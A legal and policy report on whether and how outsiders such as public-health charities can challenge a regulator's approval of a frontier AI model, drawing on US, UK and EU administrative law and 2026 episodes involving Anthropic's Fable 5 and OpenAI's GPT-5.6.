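# How outsiders can challenge a regulator's decision to approve a powerful AI model

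## What approving a model means and who does it today

A public body approves an artificial intelligence (AI) model when it decides, formally or informally, that the developer may release it. This report calls any public body that gives or withholds approval a regulator. These decisions are new and concern only the most powerful models, which can find and exploit software flaws and may also help users with dangerous biology. If a regulator holds back a model that was safe enough, the developer loses sales and its customers lose a tool. If it approves a model that was not safe enough, the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as the patients of a hospital whose network an attacker has broken into.

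An outside challenger is a person or group, other than the developer, who contests an approval. In older fields of regulation, the law gives challengers several tools. It may require the regulator to publish its reasons or to take public comments before deciding. It may let outsiders join the proceeding as parties, with rights to see evidence and to argue. A court may also review whether the decision was lawful and reasoned. Drug approval and nuclear licensing in the United States have used these tools for decades, but there is almost no experience with them in AI. They are hard to carry over because much of the evidence about dangerous models is secret. Regulatory capture, the steady shift of a regulator's decisions toward the interests of the industry it regulates, is also a danger.

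### Licence, clearance and silence

A licence, in the strict sense, is an approval that the law requires before release. No company may sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it, and nobody may run a nuclear power reactor there without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The licensing statute normally sets who decides and what test they must apply, so a challenger can point out where a decision departs from it.

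A voluntary clearance is not based on any such statute. The developer offers its model for examination, and officials examine it and then signal their assent, perhaps in a letter or a remark in a meeting. The developer could lawfully have gone ahead without asking, but it may not have felt free to do so, since the same government may be its customer and may hold other powers over it.

A regulator can also let a release go ahead by not objecting within a waiting period, which may be set by law or by an informal understanding. In the United States, for example, a company that applies to the FDA to test a new drug in humans may start after 30 days if the agency has not ordered a hold. This is the most awkward case for an outsider, because there is no document or stated reasoning to challenge.

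### Rules and decisions about one product

A general rule binds everyone in a class from then on, such as every developer whose model scores above a given mark on a given test, while an individual decision applies a standard to one named product. American law has long treated the two differently. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the Supreme Court held that landowners had a right to a hearing when the city charged them for paving their street, because the charge depended on the facts of each plot. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Court refused a hearing to an owner after Colorado raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 per cent. It reasoned that when a measure affects everyone, people must protect themselves through politics.

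The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which sets default rules for agency decisions and for lawsuits against them, kept the distinction between general rules and individual decisions. Before making a general rule, an agency must ordinarily publish a proposal, accept written comments from anyone, and respond to the important ones. This procedure is called notice and comment. The APA gives the public no general right to comment before an individual decision, where mainly those whose property or product is at stake have a claim to be heard.

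The approval of a powerful model fits this scheme badly. It is a matter between an agency and one firm, like the paving charge, but its reach is closer to that of the valuation order, because hundreds of millions of people may use the model and many more may feel the effects of its misuse. The problem is worse where the regulator has made no general rule, since the standard then exists only in the individual decisions. S&P Global (2026) reported that Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected to this in July 2026, saying that major policy increasingly took the form of private letters to single companies instead of open rules for all.

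### Why approvals draw fewer challenges than refusals

When a regulator blocks a model, the developer knows immediately that it has suffered a loss, who caused it and roughly how large it is. The developer employs the people who understand the evidence best, and the revenue at stake justifies hiring lawyers.

People harmed by a wrong approval are in a much weaker position to challenge it than a developer harmed by a wrong refusal. Each of them faces a small addition to a risk that may never come about, and those who will eventually be hurt cannot yet know it. Suppose a mistaken approval imposes an expected loss of $5 on each of ten million people. The total loss is $50 million, but no single person has reason to spend more than $5 on opposing the approval. A developer that stands to lose $20 million from a mistaken refusal would readily spend $1 million on a lawsuit, although the refusal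 does less harm overall. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with large individual stakes organise easily, while large groups with small individual stakes mostly do not.

Political blame can instead push regulators towards refusing approval. In *Free to Choose* (1980), the economists Milton and Rose Friedman argued that drug officials lean towards refusal because newspapers can name the victims of a harmful drug, while patients who die waiting for a good one remain invisible. If the same were true of AI, regulators would be careful even without outside challengers. But the argument depends on tracing the harm back to the approval. Doctors can often link an injury to a drug, whereas investigators may never learn which model an attacker used, since the attacker has no reason to reveal it. The argument also requires an official who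 is answerable for the decision, and it is currently uncertain whether anyone in the United States is.

### The United States

No federal law requires a licence simply to release an AI model, though bills before Congress would require testing for some. The main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department and one of several government AI safety institutes that test advanced models. It tests models by agreement with their developers. Earlier agreements gave its parent agency access to major models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. These agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include every leading developer, as the Congressional Research Service points out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to AI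 Law Wiki (2026).

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It instructs several agencies to build a classified benchmark of what models can do in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence service, then determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The 30 days come before this early, restricted release, although news reports often describe them as coming before public release.

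The order sets out no verdict or other step for when the 30 days end, so a developer that submits a model and hears nothing may carry on. Section 3(c) rules out reading the scheme as authority for any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under section 5(c), which uses wording routine in executive orders, the order creates no right enforceable against the United States, so neither a developer nor an outside challenger can sue on the basis of the order alone. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray noted that, because of the secrecy, the criteria will not go through the public notice and comment that usually accompanies federal standard-setting. The lawyers also expected that a voluntary scheme with wide participation would become difficult for firms to refuse.

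The order allowed 60 days to design the voluntary framework for this process. In early August, the White House announced that the framework was complete but did not publish it. The benchmark and the threshold are classified, but the framework is not, and policymakers had expected to see it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official told Axios that a document's being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the companies under review, had by then read a draft, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News returned to the subject, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The dispute over the framework's release has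 since gone to court.

Outsiders know the framework's contents only from people who attended briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, a covered model is a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define "state of the art". The framework therefore leaves out open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports the same exemption, citing three people familiar with the policy. Officials told companies that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). Various administration officials run the review, rather than a single agency, according to Fortune (2026), so a challenger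 would be unsure whom to name as the opponent.

#### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The administration imposed a licence requirement by other means ten days after signing an order that disclaimed licensing. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of one model: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cyber-defence partners. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

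The government probably used an "is informed" letter, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Export-control rules let the Commerce Department use such a letter to tell one company that it now needs a licence, with immediate effect and without notice and comment. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the legal authority plausible but was unsure whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. No one had tested this, because this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and the export-control statute bars most ordinary suits against the agency. Jeffrey Kessler, who is in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the letter had not gone through review by other departments and had not needed to. S&P Global reported that he also said companies now knew the agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the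 path in the June executive order. His testimony makes it hard to describe participation as purely voluntary.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the result as enabling a cyber weapon and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix it. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every model the company tried, including some much weaker ones, could reproduce the single working exploit in the Amazon report. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result, and outsiders had no neutral finding to compare them with.

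The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. By then, the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to future models and a share of its computing power for testing and research. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

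The episode illustrates how a developer can contest a refusal more easily than an outsider can contest an approval. Anthropic had no published standard to appeal to and no court case under way, yet it answered in public the same day, met the officials concerned and had the order lifted in 18 days. The Commerce Secretary himself described the decision to allow Fable's release again as an approval. Someone who believed that the Amazon researchers had found a real danger had no comparable way to take part in those talks.

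#### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's case involved no legal order. In late June two White House offices asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June with a preview for around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI proposed the companies and the government gave feedback. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called the arrangement a short-term step and argued against making it the "long-term default".

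CAISI tested the model further, and the general release followed on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July quoted a source as saying that the administration had given a "green light". A White House official rejected the phrase: "No such permission is required or granted." By the official's account, the timing was entirely OpenAI's choice. But Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration. In substance, this looks like a voluntary clearance with conditions. The official's denial still matters, because anyone who wants to contest a decision must first show that one was made.

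Critics of these episodes have mostly focused on the effects on companies. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports the worry that an informal system with no published criteria and no appeal lets the government pick which firms reach the market and leaves the others without legal recourse. People who fear that the government has approved a model too easily also have no criteria to cite and no way to appeal, but critics have given them far less attention.

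### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models before and after release, by agreement. Anthropic, for instance, said the institute spent weeks before Fable's launch working on breaking the model's safeguards. No Act of Parliament empowers the institute to demand a model, delay a release or issue a licence. If a developer ignored its advice, the institute could do little more than warn ministers or publish its findings. It publishes some of its results, but as research, not as the grounds for a decision. Its tests may well influence developers, but in law the developer alone decides whether to release a model. Germany resolved in June 2026 to set up its own institute, which LawAI (2026) describes as an effort to strengthen the government's understanding of advanced models.

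The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding law, but it lets a company place a general-purpose model on the market without the European Commission's prior approval. The company must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Their developers must notify the Commission, test the models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

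The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can require documents and evaluate a model itself, if necessary with access to the source code. It can call on the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market, and it can fine a developer that does not comply up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are stronger than any the UK institute has, and their legal basis is clearer than that of the American letters. But a European who thinks a newly released model is unsafe has no approval to challenge. They would have to complain that the Commission has failed to act, which is generally harder to bring before a court than a complaint about something a regulator has done.

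### Model M

The American cases of 2026 centered on cyberattacks, and developers made most of the complaints. Illustrating an outside challenge to an approval requires a different example, so the one that follows uses an invented model, Model M.

A developer submits Model M, a general-purpose model with strong abilities in biology, to a regulator that has 30 days to examine it. The regulator first approves online access, where users send requests to the developer's computers and the developer can watch for misuse and block it. The regulator then approves the release of the downloadable weights, after which anyone can run the model privately and remove its safeguards.

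The regulator bases both clearances on a single biological misuse test, meant to show whether the model would give an untrained person real help in making a dangerous pathogen. Model M passes, but a public-health charity thinks the test is flawed. From what the regulator has published, the charity infers that the testers used written questions and never watched anyone attempt laboratory work. It also infers that they left the model's safeguards on, so the test reveals little about what the model could do if a user removed them. The charity cannot check further because some of the questions and the pass mark are classified. A rival developer also objects, claiming that the regulator held the rival's model to a stricter standard. The rival would profit from any delay to Model M.

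The two clearances differ in how far anyone can undo them. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all its users within hours of the June order, and Model M's developer could do the same while the model runs only on its own machines. Once other people have copied the weights, an order to the developer can't remove those copies. The American framework, as reporters have described it, would catch neither problem, because its benchmark measures cyber capabilities, not biological ones, and the framework exempts open-weight models.

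## When a clearance counts as a decision that can be challenged

The public-health charity would have to show that an American court could review the regulator's decision before the court would consider the flaws in Model M's biology test. The APA lets people sue over "final agency action" when they have no other adequate remedy in court. If an AI clearance did not come from an agency, or was not final, the court would dismiss the case without considering whether the model was safe.

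### The test in Bennett v. Spear

The Supreme Court set out the modern test of finality in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). Ranches and irrigation districts in Oregon objected to a report by the Fish and Wildlife Service, which had concluded that a federal irrigation project endangered two species of fish. The report was formally advice to the Bureau of Reclamation, which ran the project.

Under *Bennett*, an agency's action can be challenged only if the agency has finished deciding, so a draft or a tentative view does not count. The action must also settle rights or obligations, or have legal consequences. According to the summary in vLex's *Bennett v. Spear*, the Service's report met both conditions. The Bureau could depart from the report's advice, but it had legal protection for any fish it killed only if it followed the Service's conditions, and it risked penalties if it didn't.

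The Court applied the test generously in *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016). Three peat-mining companies had asked the Corps whether their land contained waters under federal protection, and the Corps said it did. A "no" would have protected them from enforcement by both the Corps and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for five years. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that denying the companies this safe harbour was a legal consequence. The Corps' power to revise its answer on new information made no difference, since agencies commonly have that power.

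Justice Elena Kagan thought an agreement that bound both agencies to the Corps' answer was central to making that answer final, while Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg would have found it final without the agreement. The disagreement matters for AI because one office may clear a model without binding other offices that could still act against it.

### Four ways of approving Model M

A licence is the easiest approval to challenge. If Congress made it unlawful to release Model M without a licence, granting one would end the regulator's deliberation and make the release lawful. The licence would therefore be a final decision, even if the regulator could later revoke it.

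Whether a court will review a letter of no objection depends on what the regulator gives up by sending it. If the letter prevents the regulator from acting against the developer for a year, it resembles the safe harbour in *Hawkes*. If officials write only that they have no objection at present, they have given up nothing, and a court would probably decline to review the letter.

In a dispute from the 1980s, a court treated the two differently within one approval. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, wrote that they would not recommend enforcement against a new options-trading system for operating without registering as an exchange. The Chicago Board of Trade, an established exchange, sued. In *Board of Trade v. SEC* (1989), a federal appeals court refused to review the letter, but it reviewed the SEC's formal registration of the company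 that settled the system's trades and required the SEC to decide whether the system was an exchange. The charity might likewise look for a formal permit in the approval of Model M and challenge that.

A voluntary clearance probably would not count as a decision that can be challenged. The developer was legally free to release Model M before the regulator examined it and still is afterwards, so the clearance changes nobody's rights. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describe the American arrangement as licensing in all but name, but courts have usually required a decision to have a legal effect. In *Reliable Automatic Sprinkler v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2003), agency staff told a manufacturer that they intended to find its sprinklers hazardous and asked for voluntary corrective action.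 The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the agency had not yet taken final action, even though the manufacturer was under obvious pressure to comply.

Hylas (2017), in *Final Agency Action in the Administrative Procedure Act*, criticised the requirement of legal consequences because it seems to prevent courts from reviewing non-binding guidance until an agency enforces it. A regulated company may be able to challenge the guidance later, when the agency brings a case against it. The charity can't count on that, because a regulator that has cleared Model M has no reason to bring an enforcement case. Another law could still give a voluntary clearance legal effect. If a state gave developers a defence to negligence claims whenever a federal regulator had cleared their model, the clearance would make it harder for future victims to win those claims, and the charity's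 argument would be much stronger.

If a 30-day window passes without a response from the regulator, the charity must first show that the regulator acted at all. The APA's definition of agency action includes a "failure to act", as the Court noted in *Sackett v. Envtl. Prot. Agency* (vLex). But in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Court limited lawsuits over inaction to cases where an agency has failed to take a specific step that the law requires. The June executive order doesn't require a decision on day 30, so a court could not order the government to make one.

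Even under a full licensing statute, a challenge can fail because the regulator never acted. In 2014 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission split two to two over the results of an electricity auction in New England. The new rates took effect automatically under the statute when the commission failed to act in time. The advocacy group Public Citizen and the state of Connecticut sued, but the D.C. Circuit held in 2016 that the deadlock was not an agency action it could review.

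### Choices not to enforce, and choices by the President

A regulator with the power to stop Model M might decide not to stop it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death had asked the FDA to act against the use of drugs for lethal injection, a purpose for which it had never approved them. The FDA refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume that they cannot review such refusals, because an agency must choose where to spend limited resources and, like a prosecutor, is usually better placed than a judge to choose. A challenger can overcome the presumption by pointing to a statute that limits the agency's choice. The charity would therefore need a law that requires the regulator to intervene when a model shows certain dangers, since a law that only allows it to intervene would be of little use.

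Whether a decision can be challenged also depends on who makes it. After the 1990 census, Massachusetts lost a seat in the House of Representatives, partly because of how the Commerce Department had counted federal employees overseas. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the department's report was not final, because the President could still order changes before sending the figures to Congress. The state could not challenge the President's action under the APA either, because the President is not an "agency" under that law. Constitutional challenges to the President's actions remained possible.

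If the regulator only advised on Model M and the President decided, *Franklin* could prevent APA review of both the advice and the decision. A White House office may count as an agency if it has its own authority, but courts have generally not treated offices that only advise and assist the President as agencies. The reported "green light" for GPT-5.6 is therefore a poor target, because even if a challenger proved that someone gave it, that person might not have belonged to an agency. The National Security Agency is an agency, but designating a model as "covered" starts the government's examination of the model and does not approve it.

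### The export-control bar and what survives it

A challenger who satisfies *Bennett* can still lose if the Commerce Department acted under its export-control powers, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's functions under the Act from the APA's provisions on notice and comment and judicial review. The exemption covers decisions to permit as well as decisions to restrict. When the department lifted its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, someone who thought the models were still dangerous could not have used the APA to contest that decision.

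Constitutional claims can be brought even when the APA does not allow a challenge. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Central Intelligence Agency had dismissed a man after he disclosed that he was gay. The Supreme Court held that he could not contest the dismissal under the APA but could argue that it violated the Constitution. It would not read a statute as barring constitutional claims unless Congress had said so very clearly. Dong (2026) argues in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that the same reasoning applies to export controls.

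A court may also hear a claim that an agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers. In *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958), the labour board had put professional and non-professional employees in one bargaining unit without letting the professionals vote on it, which the statute expressly forbade. The Supreme Court let the suit proceed even though the statute gave no right to review at that stage. The agency must have broken a specific and mandatory prohibition; an ordinary misreading of a statute is not enough. The Court stressed in *NRC v. Texas* (2025) that such claims rarely succeed.

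Dong, who works for a legal advocacy group, applies the doctrine to the approval of Nvidia's chip sales to China. In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could have licences to sell its H20 chips there if it paid the government 15 per cent of the revenue, and in December he announced a 25 per cent charge for the more advanced H200. The export-control statute forbids any fee in connection with a licence application. According to Dong, this is the kind of clear command that the plaintiffs in two earlier challenges to the department's authority could not identify. The government could answer that the 25 per cent is an import duty, which customs officers collect when the chips pass through the United States for testing, but Dong regards the separation between the duty and the licence as a formality.

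The argument is promising because it rests on a flat prohibition. The charity is unlikely to succeed with a similar argument, because its complaint about Model M, that the regulator relied on a weak test, is about the quality of a judgement. Constitutional claims are also unlikely to help it, since the Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the guarantee of due process generally does not require the government to protect people from private violence. Both exceptions are therefore more useful to a developer whose model the government has blocked than to people who fear a model it has allowed.

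### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The lawsuit over the June order came from an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech. The San Jose, California, company builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and relied on Anthropic's models. Its software team includes Canadians working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). On 23 June 2026 Legion asked the federal district court in Washington to cancel the order, describing the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Anthropic did not join the case.

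MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that Legion sought a preliminary injunction, alleging that the order exceeded the export-control statute and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (the basis of most US sanctions) and violated the APA. The export-control bar applies directly to the APA claim. The other claims face the narrow *ultra vires* test, unless the court finds another basis for reviewing them.

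Legion had serious arguments that the order was unlawful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, yet cut off foreign nationals of every country. The rules treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but someone who sends Fable a question never sees its weights or source code. These points might have been enough in an ordinary APA case, but to win an *ultra vires* claim, Legion would have to show more than that the department had strained the meaning of "release".

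Legion also argued that Fable and its outputs are "informational materials", which the government may not restrict under the emergency-powers statute. That limit is explicit, so it suits an *ultra vires* claim better. But the department's letter cited the export-control statute, which has no such limit.

Fable 5 was back online eight days after Legion sued, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). No ruling is publicly known, and the current status of the case is unclear. The government could argue that the case is moot, meaning the court has nothing left to remedy, especially since the APA does not allow money damages. Legion could reply that a defendant normally can't escape judgment by stopping conduct it remains free to resume. The department's later remark to Congress about the "tools at our disposal" would support that reply.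 Even so, the department lifted this order faster than most lawsuits reach judgment.

Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon did lead to a court ruling on the department's decision. A divided panel of the D.C. Circuit held that the department was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Congress had authorized that court to review such exclusions.

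### Britain and the European Union

English courts have been more willing to review bodies that lack statutory powers. In *R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Datafin* (1987), Datafin, a bidder for a printing company, complained that a rival was breaking the City of London's takeover code. The Panel, a private body with no statutory powers at the time, rejected the complaint. The Court of Appeal held that it could review the Panel because the Panel performed a public function with serious consequences for the market. Datafin lost on the facts, but the court had reviewed a decision that cleared its rival's conduct.

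Later courts limited the principle. In 1993, the Court of Appeal refused to review the Jockey Club's disqualification of the Aga Khan's racehorse, because the club's authority over him came from an agreement. The UK AI Security Institute also tests by agreement, but it is part of a government department, so a challenger would hardly need *Datafin* to show that it is a public body. The challenger would have more difficulty identifying a decision. If the institute told the developer of Model M that its biology test had raised no concern, a court might treat the statement as technical advice with no effect on anyone's position. But if ministers announced that no model should be released without the institute's agreement, and developers complied, a court could rely on *Datafin* to consider the power the institute actually held.

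EU law is closer to *Bennett*. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), the EU courts review acts "intended to produce legal effects vis-à-vis third parties". In *IBM v Commission* (1981), the Court of Justice required an act to have binding legal effects that distinctly change the applicant's legal position, whatever the document is called. IBM therefore could not challenge the European Commission's preliminary statement of its competition case against the company, but could challenge a final decision. An informal assurance that the Commission had no concerns about Model M would probably fail this test.

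The AI Act does provide for one decision that resembles an approval. If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission may make the promise binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Competition law has a similar procedure, and an outsider has won a court challenge to a decision made under it. In *Groupe Canal+ v Commission* (2020), the Court of Justice annulled a decision accepting commitments from the film studio Paramount, because the commitments interfered with the contractual rights of the French broadcaster Canal+. The charity has no contract with Model M's developer, so showing that such a decision affected it would be harder.

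### Writing a reviewable clearance into law

Congress could remove most of the American obstacles by statute. It would have to assign the decision on Model M to a named agency rather than the President, and require a written approval or refusal by a deadline. It would also have to give the approval legal effect, either by making release without it unlawful or by having it protect the developer from some penalty. Congress should also set a standard that judges can apply, since the APA excludes from review decisions that the law leaves wholly to an agency's discretion. If the agency used export-control powers, the statute would have to expressly lift the bar on APA review.

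An AI statute needs a clause for cases where the regulator doesn't act within the 30 days, and the electricity case provides a model. In 2018 Congress amended the Federal Power Act so that when a tied vote lets a rate take effect, the law treats the commission's failure to act as an order accepting the rate. Each commissioner must also put a written explanation in the record. An AI statute could likewise treat the end of the 30 days as an approval and require the agency to explain it. Congress could also prohibit a few kinds of clearance outright, such as clearing downloadable weights that the regulator has tested only with safeguards on. Outsiders could then bring an *ultra vires* claim against a clearance that broke the prohibition, even if other review were unavailable.

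The main bill on the subject mostly concerns restrictions. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would not count as final agency action and would lapse after at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed, and the federal district court in Washington could review it. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a hearing for the developer but none for anyone else. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as introduced on 23 July and pending in committee.

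The bill would still leave outsiders one decision they could try to challenge, the rescission of an order. The Secretary would have to publish written reasons for rescinding an order, with redactions. Because a rescission would lift a legal ban, a challenger could argue that it is final, and the bill's section on emergency orders does not exclude APA review of it. Routine judgements about safety would be harder to challenge, because the largest developers would hire private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department, and a private verifier's favourable report is not agency action. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) asks Congress for judicial review of attempts to restrict models but does not ask for the same review of approvals.

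#### Would review drive developers away from testing?

A developer that voluntarily submits Model M for testing might expose itself to a lawsuit that a competitor would avoid by skipping the test. Developers are already unsure what they gain from taking part. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reported that uncertainty about the trade-offs could undermine the programme. The objection is strong if the scheme is truly voluntary, because even a small risk of litigation may outweigh an unclear benefit.

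The prospect of lawsuits is less likely to deter developers that have other reasons to take part. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were already submitting models in 2024. The June order has since made it riskier to stay out. Anthropic got Fable back on terms that included a promise to report malicious use, according to the law firm Steptoe. A company under that sort of pressure is unlikely to leave the programme merely because a charity might sue the regulator.

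*Hawkes* provides some evidence from another field. The Corps told the Supreme Court that landowners would have had no separate answer to challenge if it had never offered the service. The Court agreed but did not consider this a reason to deny review, and the Corps kept giving such answers on request after it lost. But the landowners who sued had asked for the answer themselves and wanted a right to contest it. AI developers might react differently, because they would be exposing their own approvals to challenges by others.

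Congress could make the risk worth taking by giving cleared developers a benefit, such as protection from certain penalties for a year. That benefit would also be the legal consequence that *Bennett* requires. Congress could limit judicial review to cases where a developer asks for the protected status, which would keep exploratory testing out of court. Regulators might still prefer to approve models by phone and deny having made a decision. If only a written clearance conferred the protection, developers would have a reason to insist on one.

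## Published reasons for an approval

A written approval may be only one sentence long. If the regulator wrote only that it had approved Model M, the public-health charity would have a decision to challenge but little idea what was wrong with it.

People who ask for transparency may want a regulator to publish its criteria, its evidence, its reasons or its record of disagreement. The criteria are the question the regulator asked and the result that would have made it refuse approval. The evidence is what the testers did and found. The reasons explain why that evidence met the criteria. The record of disagreement shows which officials or advisers objected and how the person in charge answered them. Publishing one of these does not supply the others. For example, a charity challenging the approval could have every test score without knowing what score would have failed. It could also know the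 pass mark without knowing that some of the testers distrusted the test.

### Why reasons bind a regulator

The reasons have a legal force that the rest lacks. In the late 1930s, the managers of an American utility holding company bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the SEC was considering plans to reorganise it. The plan they favoured would have given them more than 10 per cent of the new company's common stock. The SEC found no fraud, but it made them surrender the shares at cost plus 4 per cent interest. It said it was applying principles that courts had already set for people in positions of trust.

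In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the SEC had based its order on a rule it believed courts had laid down, but the U.S. Supreme Court found that they had not. The SEC's lawyers also argued that the agency's long experience of reorganisations justified a strict approach. That may have been a good reason, but the Court would not uphold the order on a ground the SEC had not relied on when it made the decision. Congress had given the judgement to the agency, and a court that supplied a better reason would be making the judgement itself. Courts are less strict in other cases. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* points out that they regularly uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and that an appeal court may affirm a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason.

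The SEC then reconsidered and imposed the same terms, justifying them by its own experience and the statute. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this second order in 1947 and stressed that an agency must explain its decision clearly enough that judges do not have to guess at its reasoning. The rule still holds. Lawson and Postell (2023) cite *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), in which the Court declined to consider new reasons that the department had offered nine months after deciding to end a programme for immigrants brought to the country as children.

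Suppose the regulator approved Model M because it passed the biology test. After the charity sues, government lawyers argue that the release added little danger because rival models already offer the same help. Under *Chenery*, the court would disregard that argument, but the regulator could still adopt it in a fresh decision and approve the model again. The charity would at least have made the regulator reconsider, but this would come too late if the model's weights had been released for download, because the developer can switch off only online access.

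*Chenery* limits the reasons an agency may rely on, but it does not require the agency to publish any when it decides. The APA requires a brief statement of grounds when an agency denies a written application but not when it grants one, so the developer of a blocked model has a better claim to an explanation than people who fear an approved one. English law also has no general duty to give reasons, but the UK Supreme Court found that a council had such a duty in a case similar to the charity's. In *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), councillors approved a large housing development in protected countryside against their own planning officers' advice. A conservation group sued, and the Court cancelled the permission because the council had not properly explained why it disagreed with the officers. The EU treaties require every legal act to include reasons.

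### What drug and nuclear regulators publish

The American drug statute requires much more than a brief statement. Under the U.S. Code (2011), the FDA must publish a summary review within 48 hours of approving a drug, apart from any parts that need redaction. The summary must cover disagreements within the review team, how the agency resolved them, and why anyone refused to concur. If the drug has a new active ingredient, the FDA must also publish a full "action package" within 30 days, including the documents it generated during its review. The package names only staff who took part in the decision and agree to be named. Managers may not change a scientific review once it is final. The statute does not authorise the release of trade secrets or confidential commercial information.

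The European Medicines Agency publishes a public assessment report for each drug authorised through it, with confidential commercial material removed. If its scientific committee cannot agree, the committee's opinion includes the minority's reasons. The agency also explains its refusals. The FDA long kept its refusal letters confidential, but it published more than 200 of them in July 2025. That September it released 89 more and promised to publish new ones soon after sending them.

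The secrecy had left the public dependent on the companies' own accounts. In a 2015 *BMJ* paper, Lurie and colleagues compared 61 FDA refusal letters with the companies' announcements. The press releases contained only about one in seven of the FDA's points.

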